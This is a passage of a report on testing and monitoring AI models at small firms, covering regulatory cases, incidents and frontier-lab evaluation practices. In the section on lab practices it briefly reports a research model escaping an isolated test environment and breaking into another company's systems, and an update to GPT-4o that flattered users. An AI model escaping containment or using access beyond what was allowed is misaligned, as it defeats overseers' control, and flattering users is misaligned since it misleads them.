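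Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025, imposes no fine. It bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence at the time, and each later breach could cost up to $53,088. Workado must also email its subscribers about the settlement. For any test that supports a claim, it must keep records of:

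- the test data, where they came from and how many examples of each kind they contain
- why those data suit the way people are expected to use the product
- how it prepared the test data, and whether it prepared the training data in the same way
- what it did to keep training examples out of the test
- why it chose its method and measures, and the full counts of right and wrong answers of each kind

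A small firm could answer these points on a single page. To do so, someone at Workado would have had to explain why a test on research abstracts was suitable for marketing copy.

In comments on the proposed order, EPIC (2025), an American privacy group, asked the FTC to require independent testing before Workado made any more accuracy claims, because ordinary customers cannot test a detector themselves. The FTC declined, saying the order already required evidence. EPIC is right about customers, but an outside test helps only if the tester picks suitable texts. Others had already tested Workado's model, and the FTC alleges that Workado quoted the wrong result.

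Customers might have benefited more from seeing the evidence. The FTC's Federal Register notice, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), described a requirement that the company publish a statement of the evidence on its web pages. The final order contains no such requirement, although one of its definitions still mentions the statement.

### Earnest's lending decisions

Earnest Operations, a student lender in Oakland, California, is the most fully documented of the three, but it is doubtful whether it counts as a small firm. Siviq's *Navient Corporation*, a summary of benefit-plan filings, lists 214 participants in a severance plan for Earnest's employees in 2023 and 237 in 2024. If the plan covers nearly everyone, Earnest has just under 250 staff. But it is a wholly owned subsidiary of Navient, a listed company that agreed in 2017 to buy it for $155 million. According to Navient's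 *Form 10-K*, its annual report to investors, Navient lends under the Earnest brand and made $2.5 billion of private education loans in 2025.

A firm's headcount is also a poor guide to how many people its model affects. Sheldon (2025), Navient's general counsel, told a group of US senators that the company had lent to 13,242 students and refinanced the loans of 15,283 borrowers in 2024. That is more than 100 borrowers for each person in the severance plan.

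In July 2025 Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million and change its practices. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office contains the allegations and the terms. Earnest denies the allegations and any violation of law, and says it settled to avoid the uncertainty of a dispute. *No AI Law?* (Metrey, 2025), a law firm's summary of the case, reports that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but the agreement records the denial.

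Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015. Its first model for these loans was a scorecard, which adds up points for different facts about an applicant. Staff chose the facts and weights by hand, based on what they thought would predict default. A new lender has little alternative, since it has no record of who repaid. Even an established lender has few defaults to learn from. Sheldon puts defaults on refinanced loans at 0.59% of the money lent since 2020. The attorney general objected that Earnest had no firm procedure for checking whether the facts its staff had chosen predicted repayment.

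Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a committee to approve any exception to the model's decisions. But the attorney general alleges that until 2018 underwriters, the employees who assess applications, could override the model on both approval and price. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no written guidance on how to weigh them. An applicant with a job at a top law firm, for example, could get a better rate than the score justified. Earnest did not routinely record how underwriters made these exceptions, and some applicants with similar finances got different answers.

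According to the attorney general, Earnest then designed the model for its new student loans, launched in 2019, at least partly to replicate the earlier refinancing decisions. An ordinary test would not detect this fault, because it would treat the underwriters' decisions as the correct answers. If Earnest had recorded each override with a reason, it could have removed the doubtful ones from the training data, or compared how those loans turned out with the model's predictions.

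American lenders must give applicants specific reasons for turning them down. Earnest's employees chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu, which at various times omitted facts that the models used, such as the applicant's school or type of degree. When the true reason was missing, the attorney general alleges, employees picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its decision. A free-text "other" option, with someone reading the entries every week, would have revealed the gaps in the menu.

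Earnest also had a policy requiring that its compliance officer receive written certification that each new lending criterion met its fair lending rules. The officer allegedly never received any. A survey that asked only whether firms had a written policy would not have revealed this.

### Testing for disparate impact

A rule has a disparate impact if it applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. The attorney general alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that one input caused it. Until September 2017, the refinancing scorecard used the cohort default rate, a US government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Two applicants with the same income and debts could therefore get different scores if they had attended different colleges. Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely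 than white applicants to lose points.

The agreement does not give approval rates for each group, so outsiders cannot tell how large the difference was. It also does not explain how the attorney general's office determined applicants' race. American lenders generally may not ask for it on loans like these, so testers usually estimate it from surnames and addresses. These estimates are often wrong for individuals but can still reveal a large difference between groups.

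Suppose a lender receives 1,200 applications. It counts approvals for each group, then rescores the same applications without the college default rate.

| | Group A | Group B | Group B's rate ÷ Group A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved using the college default rate | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 90 of 200 (45%) | 0.75 |
| Approved without it | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 0.93 |

American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, and some lenders borrow the rule. The lender should also check whether chance could explain the gap. Here the 15-point gap in the top row is about four times the variation that chance would normally produce. The four-point gap in the bottom row is about the same size as that variation, so chance could easily explain it. The college default rate therefore accounts for most of the difference.

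The lender then has to test how well the model predicts repayment without the input. If the model predicts equally well, Group B is losing loans for no benefit. If predictions become much worse, the decision is harder. Lenders have traditionally been able to defend a rule that disadvantages one group by showing that it meets a real business need that a less harmful rule would not meet.

The attorney general alleged that Earnest broke the law each time it used the college default rate, and the agreement permanently bars Earnest from using that rate or a college's ranking in any model. Earnest's owner will therefore gain nothing from testing whether a newer model could use the rate fairly. The agreement goes further than Metrey suggests. Metrey argues that the attorney general objected to the failure to test the effects of using public college data, not to the use of the data in itself.

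A firm that doesn't lend money can compare error rates in the same way. Suppose the heater firm collects 200 urgent complaints, 150 from customers who write fluently and 50 from customers who write in a second language. The model finds 126 of the 150 (84%) and 30 of the 50 (60%). The overall recall of 78% looks acceptable but doesn't show this difference. With only ten complaints from the second-language group, the firm could not tell whether it had a problem, so it may need to collect more from that group before testing.

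Disparate impact is harder to dispute when a rule excludes people outright. Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected any applicant who did not have at least a green card, which gives permanent residence in the United States, before considering whether they could repay. The attorney general alleged that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. A firm can find rules like this without statistics by writing a list of its automatic rejections.

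### What Massachusetts required

The agreement sets out in unusual detail what a regulator expects from a firm that makes decisions with its own models. Its terms bind only Earnest, and lending has stricter rules than most trades. Still, the terms are a reasonable guide to the minimum a regulator would accept, and Metrey recommends similar steps to other lenders. The table shows how the terms might apply to the heater firm.

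| Requirement | What Earnest must do | A version for the heater firm |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | At least once a year, list every lending model with its algorithm, training and test data, parameters, dates in use and test results | One spreadsheet row for each version of the model |
| Annual tests | Test models and automatic rejection rules for unfair effects every year | Compare recall between groups of customers once a year |
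| Trigger events | Define events that call for an extra test, such as a new or updated model, a credible complaint from an employee, or new regulatory guidance | Test again after retraining or adding a product line |
| Decision logs | Record each application's inputs, the model's prediction, how staff used it, the outcome and any later default, and keep records of decisions for four years | Save each message's score, the cut-off, what staff did and whether it proved urgent |
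| Human overrides | Train underwriters, control their overrides and document their decisions | Note who moved a message in the queue, and why |
| Reasons for refusals | Confirm that the reasons on every notice are specific and accurate | Needed only if the model helps to refuse something, such as a warranty claim |
| Responsibility | Appoint an oversight team with a chairperson, and let staff report concerns without repercussions | Name one employee, and a second person to whom staff can complain |

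The inventory and the trigger events are the cheapest of these for a firm with one model. Logs cost little to store, but they create a second archive of personal data that the firm has to protect and eventually delete. They are less useful to the heater firm than to Earnest, because Earnest eventually finds out who defaulted.

Nobody has shown that these measures make decisions fairer. Earnest had to review its own compliance within 180 days of the filing, correct any faults within another 90 days, and report to the attorney general within 60 days after that. It then had to submit three annual reports. The attorney general's office has promised to keep Earnest's confidential information private, so the public may never learn whether the measures worked.

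### IntelliVision's millions of faces

IntelliVision, based in San Jose, California, sells facial recognition software that other companies build into their products, including a home security system that people can open with their face. It used to belong to Nice North America, a large manufacturer of smart-home equipment, which sold the security system. On 5 November 2024, IntelliVision (2024) announced that Nice had sold it to Nipun Vision, a holding company in Silicon Valley, and that IntelliVision's founder was returning as an investor and chairman. IntelliVision also said its products ran on more than 15 million cameras and other devices. The FTC announced its case four weeks later.

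From late 2018 to early 2024, IntelliVision's website claimed that its software had "zero gender or racial bias" and was trained on "millions of faces". The FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* alleges that the company trained the software on pictures of about 100,000 people and made several altered versions of each picture.

Making altered copies is a legitimate and common technique. Changing the lighting or the angle helps a model recognise the same face in different conditions, but it adds no new faces. If the 100,000 people included 2,000 women from East Africa, 20 versions of each would make 40,000 pictures, and the training data would still contain only 2,000 such faces. For a claim about bias, the number of different people in each group matters, not the number of pictures. Likewise, a firm that adds reworded copies of its rare urgent complaints has no more different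 complaints than before.

IntelliVision also claimed that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. It had submitted its algorithms in 2019, 2022 and 2023 to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests facial recognition and publishes the results. According to the FTC, the software's error rates in those tests differed by sex and region of birth. By December 2023, the software was not among the 100 best at matching two pictures of the same person. This evidence against the claim was already on a public website, as it was in the Workado case.

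The complaint also alleges that IntelliVision had no tests to support its claims about bias. The company had tested whether a photo or video could fool the software, but not well enough to justify its claim that this was impossible, and it had not checked whether the protection worked equally well for different groups.

A firm that advertises an unbiased model has to decide what that means. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported the case against IntelliVision but did not accept equal error rates as the only definition of an unbiased system. Others might look at the developers' intentions, or at how carefully they tried to avoid disparities. But because IntelliVision had not defined the word, in Ferguson's view it needed evidence for every reasonable reading, including equal error rates. If the heater firm told retailers that its model "treats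 all customers the same", it would need to show similar recall and false alarm rates for each group. It would be safer to publish the recall figures with the number of complaints behind each.

IntelliVision settled, and the FTC made the order final in January 2025 after receiving no public comments. The order imposes no fine, but it forbids the company from making claims about accuracy or bias without competent testing. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* lists what IntelliVision must document about each test, including the number of images, the number of different people in them, any technique used to alter the images, and anything that contradicts the results. Because it must keep unfavourable results, the company cannot quietly repeat a test until it gets a good result.

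### How regulators choose their cases

The FTC can issue a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a firm has broken the law, a much lower standard than proof, and thinks a case would be in the public interest. In both of its cases here, officials could compare a claim on the firm's website with test results that others had already published. Such cases are relatively easy to build and explain. They also seem to have support from both parties, since commissioners voted 5–0 for the IntelliVision case in December 2024, under a Democratic chair, and 3–0 for the Workado case in April 2025, under a Republican one.

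A firm that uses a poor model on its own customers and doesn't advertise it makes no claim that anyone can check. The FTC would not learn about the dangerous complaints that the heater firm's system missed unless the firm told a retailer that the system caught 95% of them and somebody complained about that figure.

The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has made no false claim. EPIC urged it to call Workado's conduct unfair as well as deceptive, and the FTC refused. But the FTC has acted over how a company used a model. It reached a settlement with the retailer Rite Aid, which it had accused of failing to prevent harm from facial recognition in hundreds of stores. Few small firms could do harm on that scale, so small firms are less likely to face a case of this kind.

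Earnest was investigated as a lender, and lenders have unusually specific duties. They must give reasons for refusing a loan and must not discriminate, so an investigator can compare their records with the rules. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office repeated its view that the state's existing laws on consumer protection, discrimination and data security also cover AI. In principle, that includes any small firm with customers in the state, but a firm that uses a model to sort emails keeps far fewer records for an investigator to examine, and the people it harms may never find out that a model was involved.

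For these reasons, the files cannot show how common a fault is. Suppose 1,000 firms advertise an accuracy figure for their own model, and each year a regulator brings cases against two that have never run a suitable test. The files will contain two cases a year whether 100 of the firms have never run such a test or 900 have.

The files also lack a comparison group, because regulators rarely publish accounts of firms they investigated and found to be well run. Other lenders may have been just as lax about sign-offs and treated their applicants fairly, or may have kept perfect records and treated them badly. The Earnest agreement therefore can't show that any particular applicant was denied a loan because a sign-off was missing. Both sides also negotiated its wording. A firm that has decided to settle has little reason to dispute every detail, and a regulator may leave out whatever it could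 not establish.

The cases do not show whether small firms behave worse than large ones. Earnest has a large parent, IntelliVision had one for years, and the FTC's documents give no staff numbers for Workado. Large companies also make claims that later tests contradict. EPIC's letter cites Epic, an unrelated hospital software company that marketed an algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A later study of 27,000 patients found that the algorithm missed 67% of those who developed sepsis.

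## Incidents after release

Regulators mostly pursue false claims and unlawful decisions. If a model simply gives bad answers, the public usually finds out only when the people affected complain and a journalist follows up. Enough official documents and news coverage exist to reconstruct three such failures: a chatbot in South Korea, a water forecast in Toronto and a gun detector in Maryland.

Startups made the chatbot and the forecast. ZoomInfo's entry *Scatter Lab* lists the chatbot's maker as having 51 to 200 staff, but business directories are weak sources. It is unclear whether Omnilert, which makes the gun detector, has fewer than 250 staff.

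### A chatbot that answered with private messages

The Seoul company Scatter Lab released Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. According to *South Korea*, the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the privacy regulator's decision, the company had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. The messages came from about 600,000 users of Scatter Lab's earlier apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats for signs of affection. Luda's replies came from a separate store of 100 million messages by women in their twenties, so its users were reading sentences that real people had written to someone else.

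The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, told 채 (2021) in *Lee Lu-da 2.0* that it had tested Luda in a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people. Staff picked out biased and violent words from those conversations and banned Luda from using them. About 820,000 people then talked to Luda, and Kim admitted that the list of banned words had been insufficient.

A pilot of that size will miss some unusual behaviour. If one user in 5,000 would try a particular way of provoking the chatbot, there is a 67% chance that none of 2,000 testers tries it, but about 164 of 820,000 users will. Users also copy each other. Oh's *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* describes guides on male-dominated forums that explained how to get sexual replies from Luda.

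A list of banned words also misses replies that are offensive only in context. When asked about lesbians, Luda answered with words such as "disgusting", Buaeri reported in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. The same word would be harmless in a conversation about spoiled milk, so a filter has to check the question and the reply together.

According to Oh, a forum post about sexualising Luda caused an outcry on 30 December, and Scatter Lab issued a defensive statement on 8 January. Choi reports that Science of Love users began to protest soon afterwards that Luda was exposing their conversations, including real names and bank account numbers. The company suspended the service on 11 January.

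From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab also had model files and 1,431 KakaoTalk messages on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The messages contained 22 first names and 34 locations. One person could have read them all before the upload in about six hours, at 15 seconds each.

In its apology, the company said it had already removed names, phone numbers and addresses from the data, but the regulator found that the company had trained the model without deleting or encrypting any of them. The company may have cleaned the store of replies but not the training messages, which would explain the difference. Kim also said that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots were manipulated or "mosaics". The company says it has erased the databases, so outsiders can no longer check much of this.

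On 28 April 2021 the regulator found eight violations and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900. The earlier apps' terms mentioned "new service development", but the regulator ruled that nobody could have expected this to mean a chatbot. Jo adds in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* that the company collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts. Oh notes that the other person in each chat had never agreed to anything. The heater firm's emails raise the same problem when a customer mentions a relative's health.

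Some users also sued. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear consent. According to *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court also rejected the arguments that the company had disguised the data sufficiently and that training a chatbot was scientific research. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reports that Scatter Lab has appealed against the awards, which range from 100,000 to 400,000 won per person. If all 600,000 users had sued and won the lowest amount, the awards would have totalled 60 billion won, nearly 600 times the regulator's penalty.

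Luda returned on 27 October 2022, 21 months after the suspension. The new version writes its own sentences, and the company replaced identifying details in the training data. The company also began detecting abusive users with software and penalizing them. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that the company tested the new version for three weeks and found 99.56% of a random sample of replies safe, against a target of 99%.

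About one reply in 227 is still unsafe. If unsafe replies occur at random, a user who receives 300 replies has a 73% chance of seeing at least one. A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary chat, but much of the trouble in 2021 came from people who set out to provoke Luda. The company would need to measure replies to hostile messages separately to know whether it had fixed that problem.

### A forecast that overruled the laboratory

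Cann Forecast began as a team in a 2016 competition in Montreal, where it spent five months building a model of water quality, according to WWF-Canada's *CANN Forecast*. The model predicts levels of E. coli, a bacterium that indicates sewage. The founders tested it on the St Lawrence River using rainfall and wastewater records, according to Foresight's *Coast to Coast Cleantech Road Trip*. Most urban beaches in Quebec later used it. Toronto's beaches are on a lake, where water moves differently, so the model's success on a river was only weak evidence that it would work there.

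In June 2022 Toronto's public health department began using the model to decide when to open two of the city's most frequently contaminated beaches. The Information's *Toronto Tapped Artificial Intelligence to Warn Swimmers. The Experiment Failed* (2022) reports that the model regularly classified the water as safe on days when the water's appearance or past experience suggested otherwise. Officials dismissed residents' concerns.

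The city had reason to want a forecast, since laboratory results take about a day and the water may change in that time. But the department followed the forecast even when the latest sample showed high levels of E. coli, according to the Toronto Star. Global News reports that Toronto's health officials advise people to wait 24 to 48 hours after heavy rain before swimming, which implies that contamination often lasts longer than a day, so the previous day's sample was still useful. If the city had closed a beach whenever either the forecast or the sample was bad, swimmers would have lost some safe days and avoided some unsafe ones.

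The city could also have used the daily samples to test the model, since each day's forecast could be compared with a laboratory result a day later. The heater firm, by contrast, never gets a list of the complaints its model missed. A safe-water advocate kept a spreadsheet comparing the forecasts with the results and found the forecast right less than half the time, the Star reported. She was a critic of the system, so the city had reason to check her count, and it could have done so from its own records. If a forecast were right 90% of the time, the chance of it being wrong on five or more of ten independent days would be less than 1 in 500. But errors cluster around storms, so a few weeks of results would be a safer test than ten days.

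Overall accuracy is as weak a measure for beaches as for urgent complaints, because unsafe days are rare at most beaches. The *2025 Predictive Modeling Program Evaluation Auxiliary Report* (2026), published in February 2026 by the health unit for Windsor and Essex County in Ontario (WECHU), evaluates a similar model. It gives an overall figure of 93% when comparing predictions with measured levels, but a correlation between the two of only 0.46. Neither figure shows what share of the unsafe days the model caught. Still, WECHU did check its model against laboratory results after a season in use and published the comparison.

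Toronto was still forecasting in a later season, when Global News attributed warnings at several beaches to a predictive modelling system. The outlet's more recent coverage describes E. coli testing at ten supervised beaches, though the city may still use forecasts as well.

### A cancelled alert that still brought the police

Omnilert sells software that searches security camera images for guns. Baltimore County's public schools bought it in 2023 under a three-year contract worth $2.6 million. Trained school safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or validate it and notify the police.

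On 20 October 2025 the software flagged Taki Allen, a student who was sitting outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had been eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and the reviewers had cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, unaware of the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station because it was after hours. Police arrived at 7:23, drew their guns and handcuffed Allen.

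Maryland's inspector general for education investigated after several complaints, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings. The principal had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the video on a phone. The cancellation came as a separate text, which was easy to overlook while viewing an enlarged image. The principal noticed it only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

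If the link in the original message had led to a page marked "cancelled", the principal would have seen the reviewers' decision. Sending alerts to fewer people would also reduce false responses. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, ten of them police staff. If the district had handled 3,000 alerts, each sent to 15 people, and one message in 10,000 led somebody to act on a cancelled alert, there would have been four or five false responses. With three recipients per alert, there would have been about one.

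The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it had no attendance records to prove it. It retrained them in November and accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which included reviewing how many people receive alerts, holding training twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages.

The investigation was less convincing on the software. Omnilert attributed the false alarm to the lighting on the crisp packet and other problems with the image, whereas the inspector general attributed it to the position and movement of Allen's hand. These explanations would require different fixes. The inspector general also found no racial bias, because the software detects objects and does not consider race. Allen, who is Black, could still have been more likely to trigger an alert if the software makes more mistakes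 with darker skin or in schools with poorer lighting. Testing this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups of students.

A few weeks later, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county, WMAR reported in *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The police searched the school and found no weapon.

### Where the three cases failed

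| Case | Step that failed | Sign available | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luda | Collecting the data, then testing | Forum posts and users' complaints | Users | 12 days from forum post to suspension; about 15 months for the GitHub files |
| Toronto beaches | Deciding how to use the forecast, then monitoring it | A laboratory result for every forecast, a day later | Residents and an advocate | Reported within the same summer |
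| Kenwood High School | Passing on the result of a human check | A cancellation within two minutes | The principal | Too late: police arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation |

In these three cases, the earlier a fault was introduced, the more work it took to repair. Scatter Lab had to discard its data and model and start again. In Baltimore County the remedies were training and changes to a messaging system, and in Toronto the only change needed was a different rule for combining two numbers. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are consistent with what Sambasivan and colleagues found about faults that begin in data collection.

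In the Luda and beach cases, people outside the developer reported the problems, and the organisation in charge at first defended its system. A firm can make such warnings more useful by deciding beforehand who collects them and who may switch the model off. At the heater firm, a customer who phones to ask why nobody answered an email about a burning smell has revealed an urgent complaint that the model missed. If the model misses 40 urgent complaints a month and a quarter of those customers call, staff get ten corrections a month, provided somebody records them.

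Users could not have reported the names that were on GitHub, because they had no reason to look there. Faults of that kind need a scheduled check, such as listing each year everything the firm has published and who can open it.

### What incident databases leave out

All three cases are in the AI Incident Database, the public collection from which Gao and colleagues took their 874 incidents. Firms can use it to learn what kinds of failure occur. For example, a firm that plans to release a chatbot can read 13 press reports about Luda.

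A new incident can enter the AI Incident Database only if a report of it has been published elsewhere. The editors make an exception for "variants", which have the same system, causes and harms as a known incident, and group them under the first report. The Parkville alarm nevertheless has its own page, which lists Kenwood as a similar incident. The number of entries therefore depends partly on what the editors count as the same event.

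The rule about outside reports excludes most failures at small firms, because a journalist is unlikely to write about, for example, a repair company that answered a complaint a week late. The rule also excludes most near misses, which the database accepts only if someone outside the organisation hears of them. If the Kenwood principal had seen the cancellation, the false alert would have been one of the thousands that the district's staff have dealt with since 2023, and no newspaper would have mentioned it.

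Incident entries name the companies involved but don't systematically record how many people each one employs. Comparing small firms with large ones would require looking up each company's size at the time of the incident, often in directories as weak as the one that lists Scatter Lab.

The main obstacle to a failure rate is that nobody knows how many models are in use. The number of incidents that become public in a year is roughly:

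public incidents = models in use × share that fail × share of failures that become public

The number of entries in an incident database depends on how many models are in use, how often they fail and what share of failures the press reports, so it isn't enough to work out the failure rate. Suppose 10% of models fail each year at firms of every size. Small firms run 40,000 models, and the press reports one failure in 1,000, which produces four entries. Large firms run 4,000 models and attract more attention, so the press reports one failure in 20, which produces 20 entries. Large firms would appear to fail 50 times as often per model, although the true rates are identical. Similarly, a rise in entries from one year to the next could come from more models, worse models or more press attention.

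Calculating an incident rate requires a count of every use. Baltimore County's records come closest to this because they include the alerts that caused no trouble. According to the inspector general, fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts required staff to contact the police. That figure describes false alarms and staff workload, but not guns the cameras missed, since those produce no alert.

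## Which practices of frontier labs transfer

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general AI models, have written procedures for deciding when a model is ready for release and what to do when it fails. Many are designed for large staffs and very powerful models, but some require only a page of notes or an afternoon's work.

### What the labs do before and after release

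Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a level of dangerous ability it calls High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the next level, Critical, it must also have safeguards in place during development. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared labs' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found similar features at other labs, including commitments to halt development under certain conditions and a timetable for tests.

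In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI divides the path from training to public use into three stages. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the next stage begins. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026).

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
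| Internal use | Employees, in their daily work | Training in intended behaviour, filters, monitoring |
| Public release | Customers | Training in intended behaviour, filters, later investigation |

Before releasing a model to the public, OpenAI attacks it with automated tools and publishes the test results in a document called a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for misuse, and the company investigates any safeguard that fails, even if nobody was harmed.

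Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) has more practical detail because it is meant for teams that build products on language models. It recommends running automated tests before release, then monitoring the product, collecting user feedback and reading a sample of conversations each week.

These are the companies' accounts of their own work, and a lab's use of a practice does not prove that the practice works. OpenAI already had its framework in July 2026, when one of its research models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

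### Four questions for each practice

A small firm needs to know how many person-days a practice takes, whether it requires a specialist, whether it depends on a lab's scale, and whether anyone has shown that it works outside a lab. The table gives this information for the heater firm. The person-days are the author's estimates for the first year, because no source gives measured figures.

| Practice | Estimated person-days | Specialist needed? | Dependence on scale | Evidence outside labs |
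|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release criteria written before testing | 0.5 | No | Low | Long use in drug trials and manufacturing |
| Small test set from real failures | 2 | No | Low | Company anecdotes |
| Repeated tries and variants | 0.5 | No | Low | Good evidence that they expose faults, none that firms benefit |
| Red-teaming by colleagues | 1.25 | No, for a simple model | Medium | Indirect, from incidents |
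| Model card | 0.5 | No | Low | Developers complain when documentation is missing |
| Staged release with reviews | 2.5 | No | High for rare faults | Long use in software |
| Rollback and post-mortems | 1.25 | Little | Low | Long use in software and aviation |
| Sampled human review | 1.25 | No | Low | Long use in manufacturing |
| Named safety owner | 1.75 | No | Low | Legal requirement in some industries |

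There seems to be no trial or before-and-after study of any of these practices in a small firm. The nearest evidence is two short customer stories in Anthropic's guidance. Descript, which makes video-editing software, moved from grading its agent's work by hand to having language models grade it, with people checking the grades from time to time. The team behind Bolt, an agent that builds apps, spent three months on an automated test system after its product was in wide use. Neither story compares results with and without the tests. Anthropic chose the examples, and it benefits when customers can test and adopt its new models quickly.

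Long use in another industry is also weaker evidence than a trial. Regulators check that a drug company kept to the criteria it set in advance, but the heater firm has only its own staff to check.

### Release criteria and a test set of failures

Anthropic advises teams to define success before they have a system whose behaviour they might be tempted to excuse. Drug companies similarly register a trial's main outcome before the trial starts, and manufacturers have long agreed acceptance limits before they inspect a batch.

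The heater firm could write, "We will let the model reorder the queue if it finds at least 170 of the 200 urgent complaints in the trial month and raises no more than 600 false alarms." This rule separates good models from weaker ones fairly well, since a model with a true recall of 90% would find 170 or more about 99% of the time, while one with a true recall of 80% would do so only about 4% of the time. Without the rule, a firm whose model found 161 complaints might decide afterwards that its target had been 80%.

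The firm should set the pass mark above the recall it needs, because a weaker model can pass a lower mark by luck. If it needs 80% recall and sets the mark at 160 out of 200, a model with exactly 80% recall passes about half the time, and slightly worse models pass nearly as often.

A criterion also has to allow for objections that no measurement covers. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and began withdrawing it three days later. In its published explanation, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company released it anyway because its tests and a trial with users looked good, but none of the release tests measured flattery. The heater firm could also require a written answer to any colleague's specific objection before release.

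Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple test tasks taken from real failures. It argues that early changes to a system have large effects, so a small set is enough to reveal them. The tasks can come from a bug tracker or a support queue, and the heater firm has a support queue. If the firm finds ten missed complaints a month through customers who phone about unanswered emails, it will have 30 tasks after three months. Before it has a model, it can use complaints that staff answered late.

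The set also needs messages that the model should leave alone. When Anthropic tested web search in its chat assistant, it learned that a test containing only questions that need a search rewards a model that searches for everything. The heater firm might add 20 harmless messages that look alarming, such as an order for a smoke-grey heater or a complaint about the "shocking" delivery time.

Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict on an answer. It also advises checking the grading before blaming the model. Its Claude Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic corrected such faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up.

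A set of known failures can't estimate recall, and it is too small to show a gradual decline. If a new version passes 40 of 50 tasks where the old one passed 45, the difference could well be luck. The set is best used to catch severe failures each time the firm retrains.

The firm can also train on half of these failures and reserve the other half for the test, keeping all of a customer's messages in the same half.

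### Repeated tries and variants of a question

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. In an example from Anthropic, an agent that succeeds on 75% of tries has only about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). A single test therefore overstates the reliability of a product that has to work every time.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 18 recent models. The Google researchers wrote easy questions on tasks such as counting objects, following instructions and reading signs in photographs. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with one original and three variants that changed the names, wording or layout but not the difficulty. They asked every model each question six times.

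The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. The gaps between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

If its answers were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would get a question right on all 16 tries only about 61% of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the other half from questions that it got wrong on only some tries.

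A firm can find inconsistent answers by repeating a question and blind spots by rewording it. When one of the 12 best models failed any question in a family of four, it usually failed only one and answered the other three correctly every time. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

Repeating a question is useless for an ordinary trained classifier, which always gives the same message the same score. It can help if the heater firm uses a language model to sort messages. Suppose that of 200 urgent complaints the model always finds 170, never finds 10, and finds the other 20 half the time. On a single try it finds 180 on average, a recall of 90%. If the firm asks three times and flags the message whenever any answer is "urgent", it finds about 187, or 94%. It will also raise more false alarms, and it will still miss the 10 complaints that the model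 never finds.

Testing with reworded inputs is useful for any model. An employee could take 25 urgent complaints and rewrite each in three ways, for example with spelling mistakes, in a very polite tone, or with the urgent problem, such as a scorched plug, mentioned only after two paragraphs about an invoice. At three minutes each, the 75 variants would take a little under four hours. The firm would then count how many of the 25 complaints the model flags in the original and all three variants.

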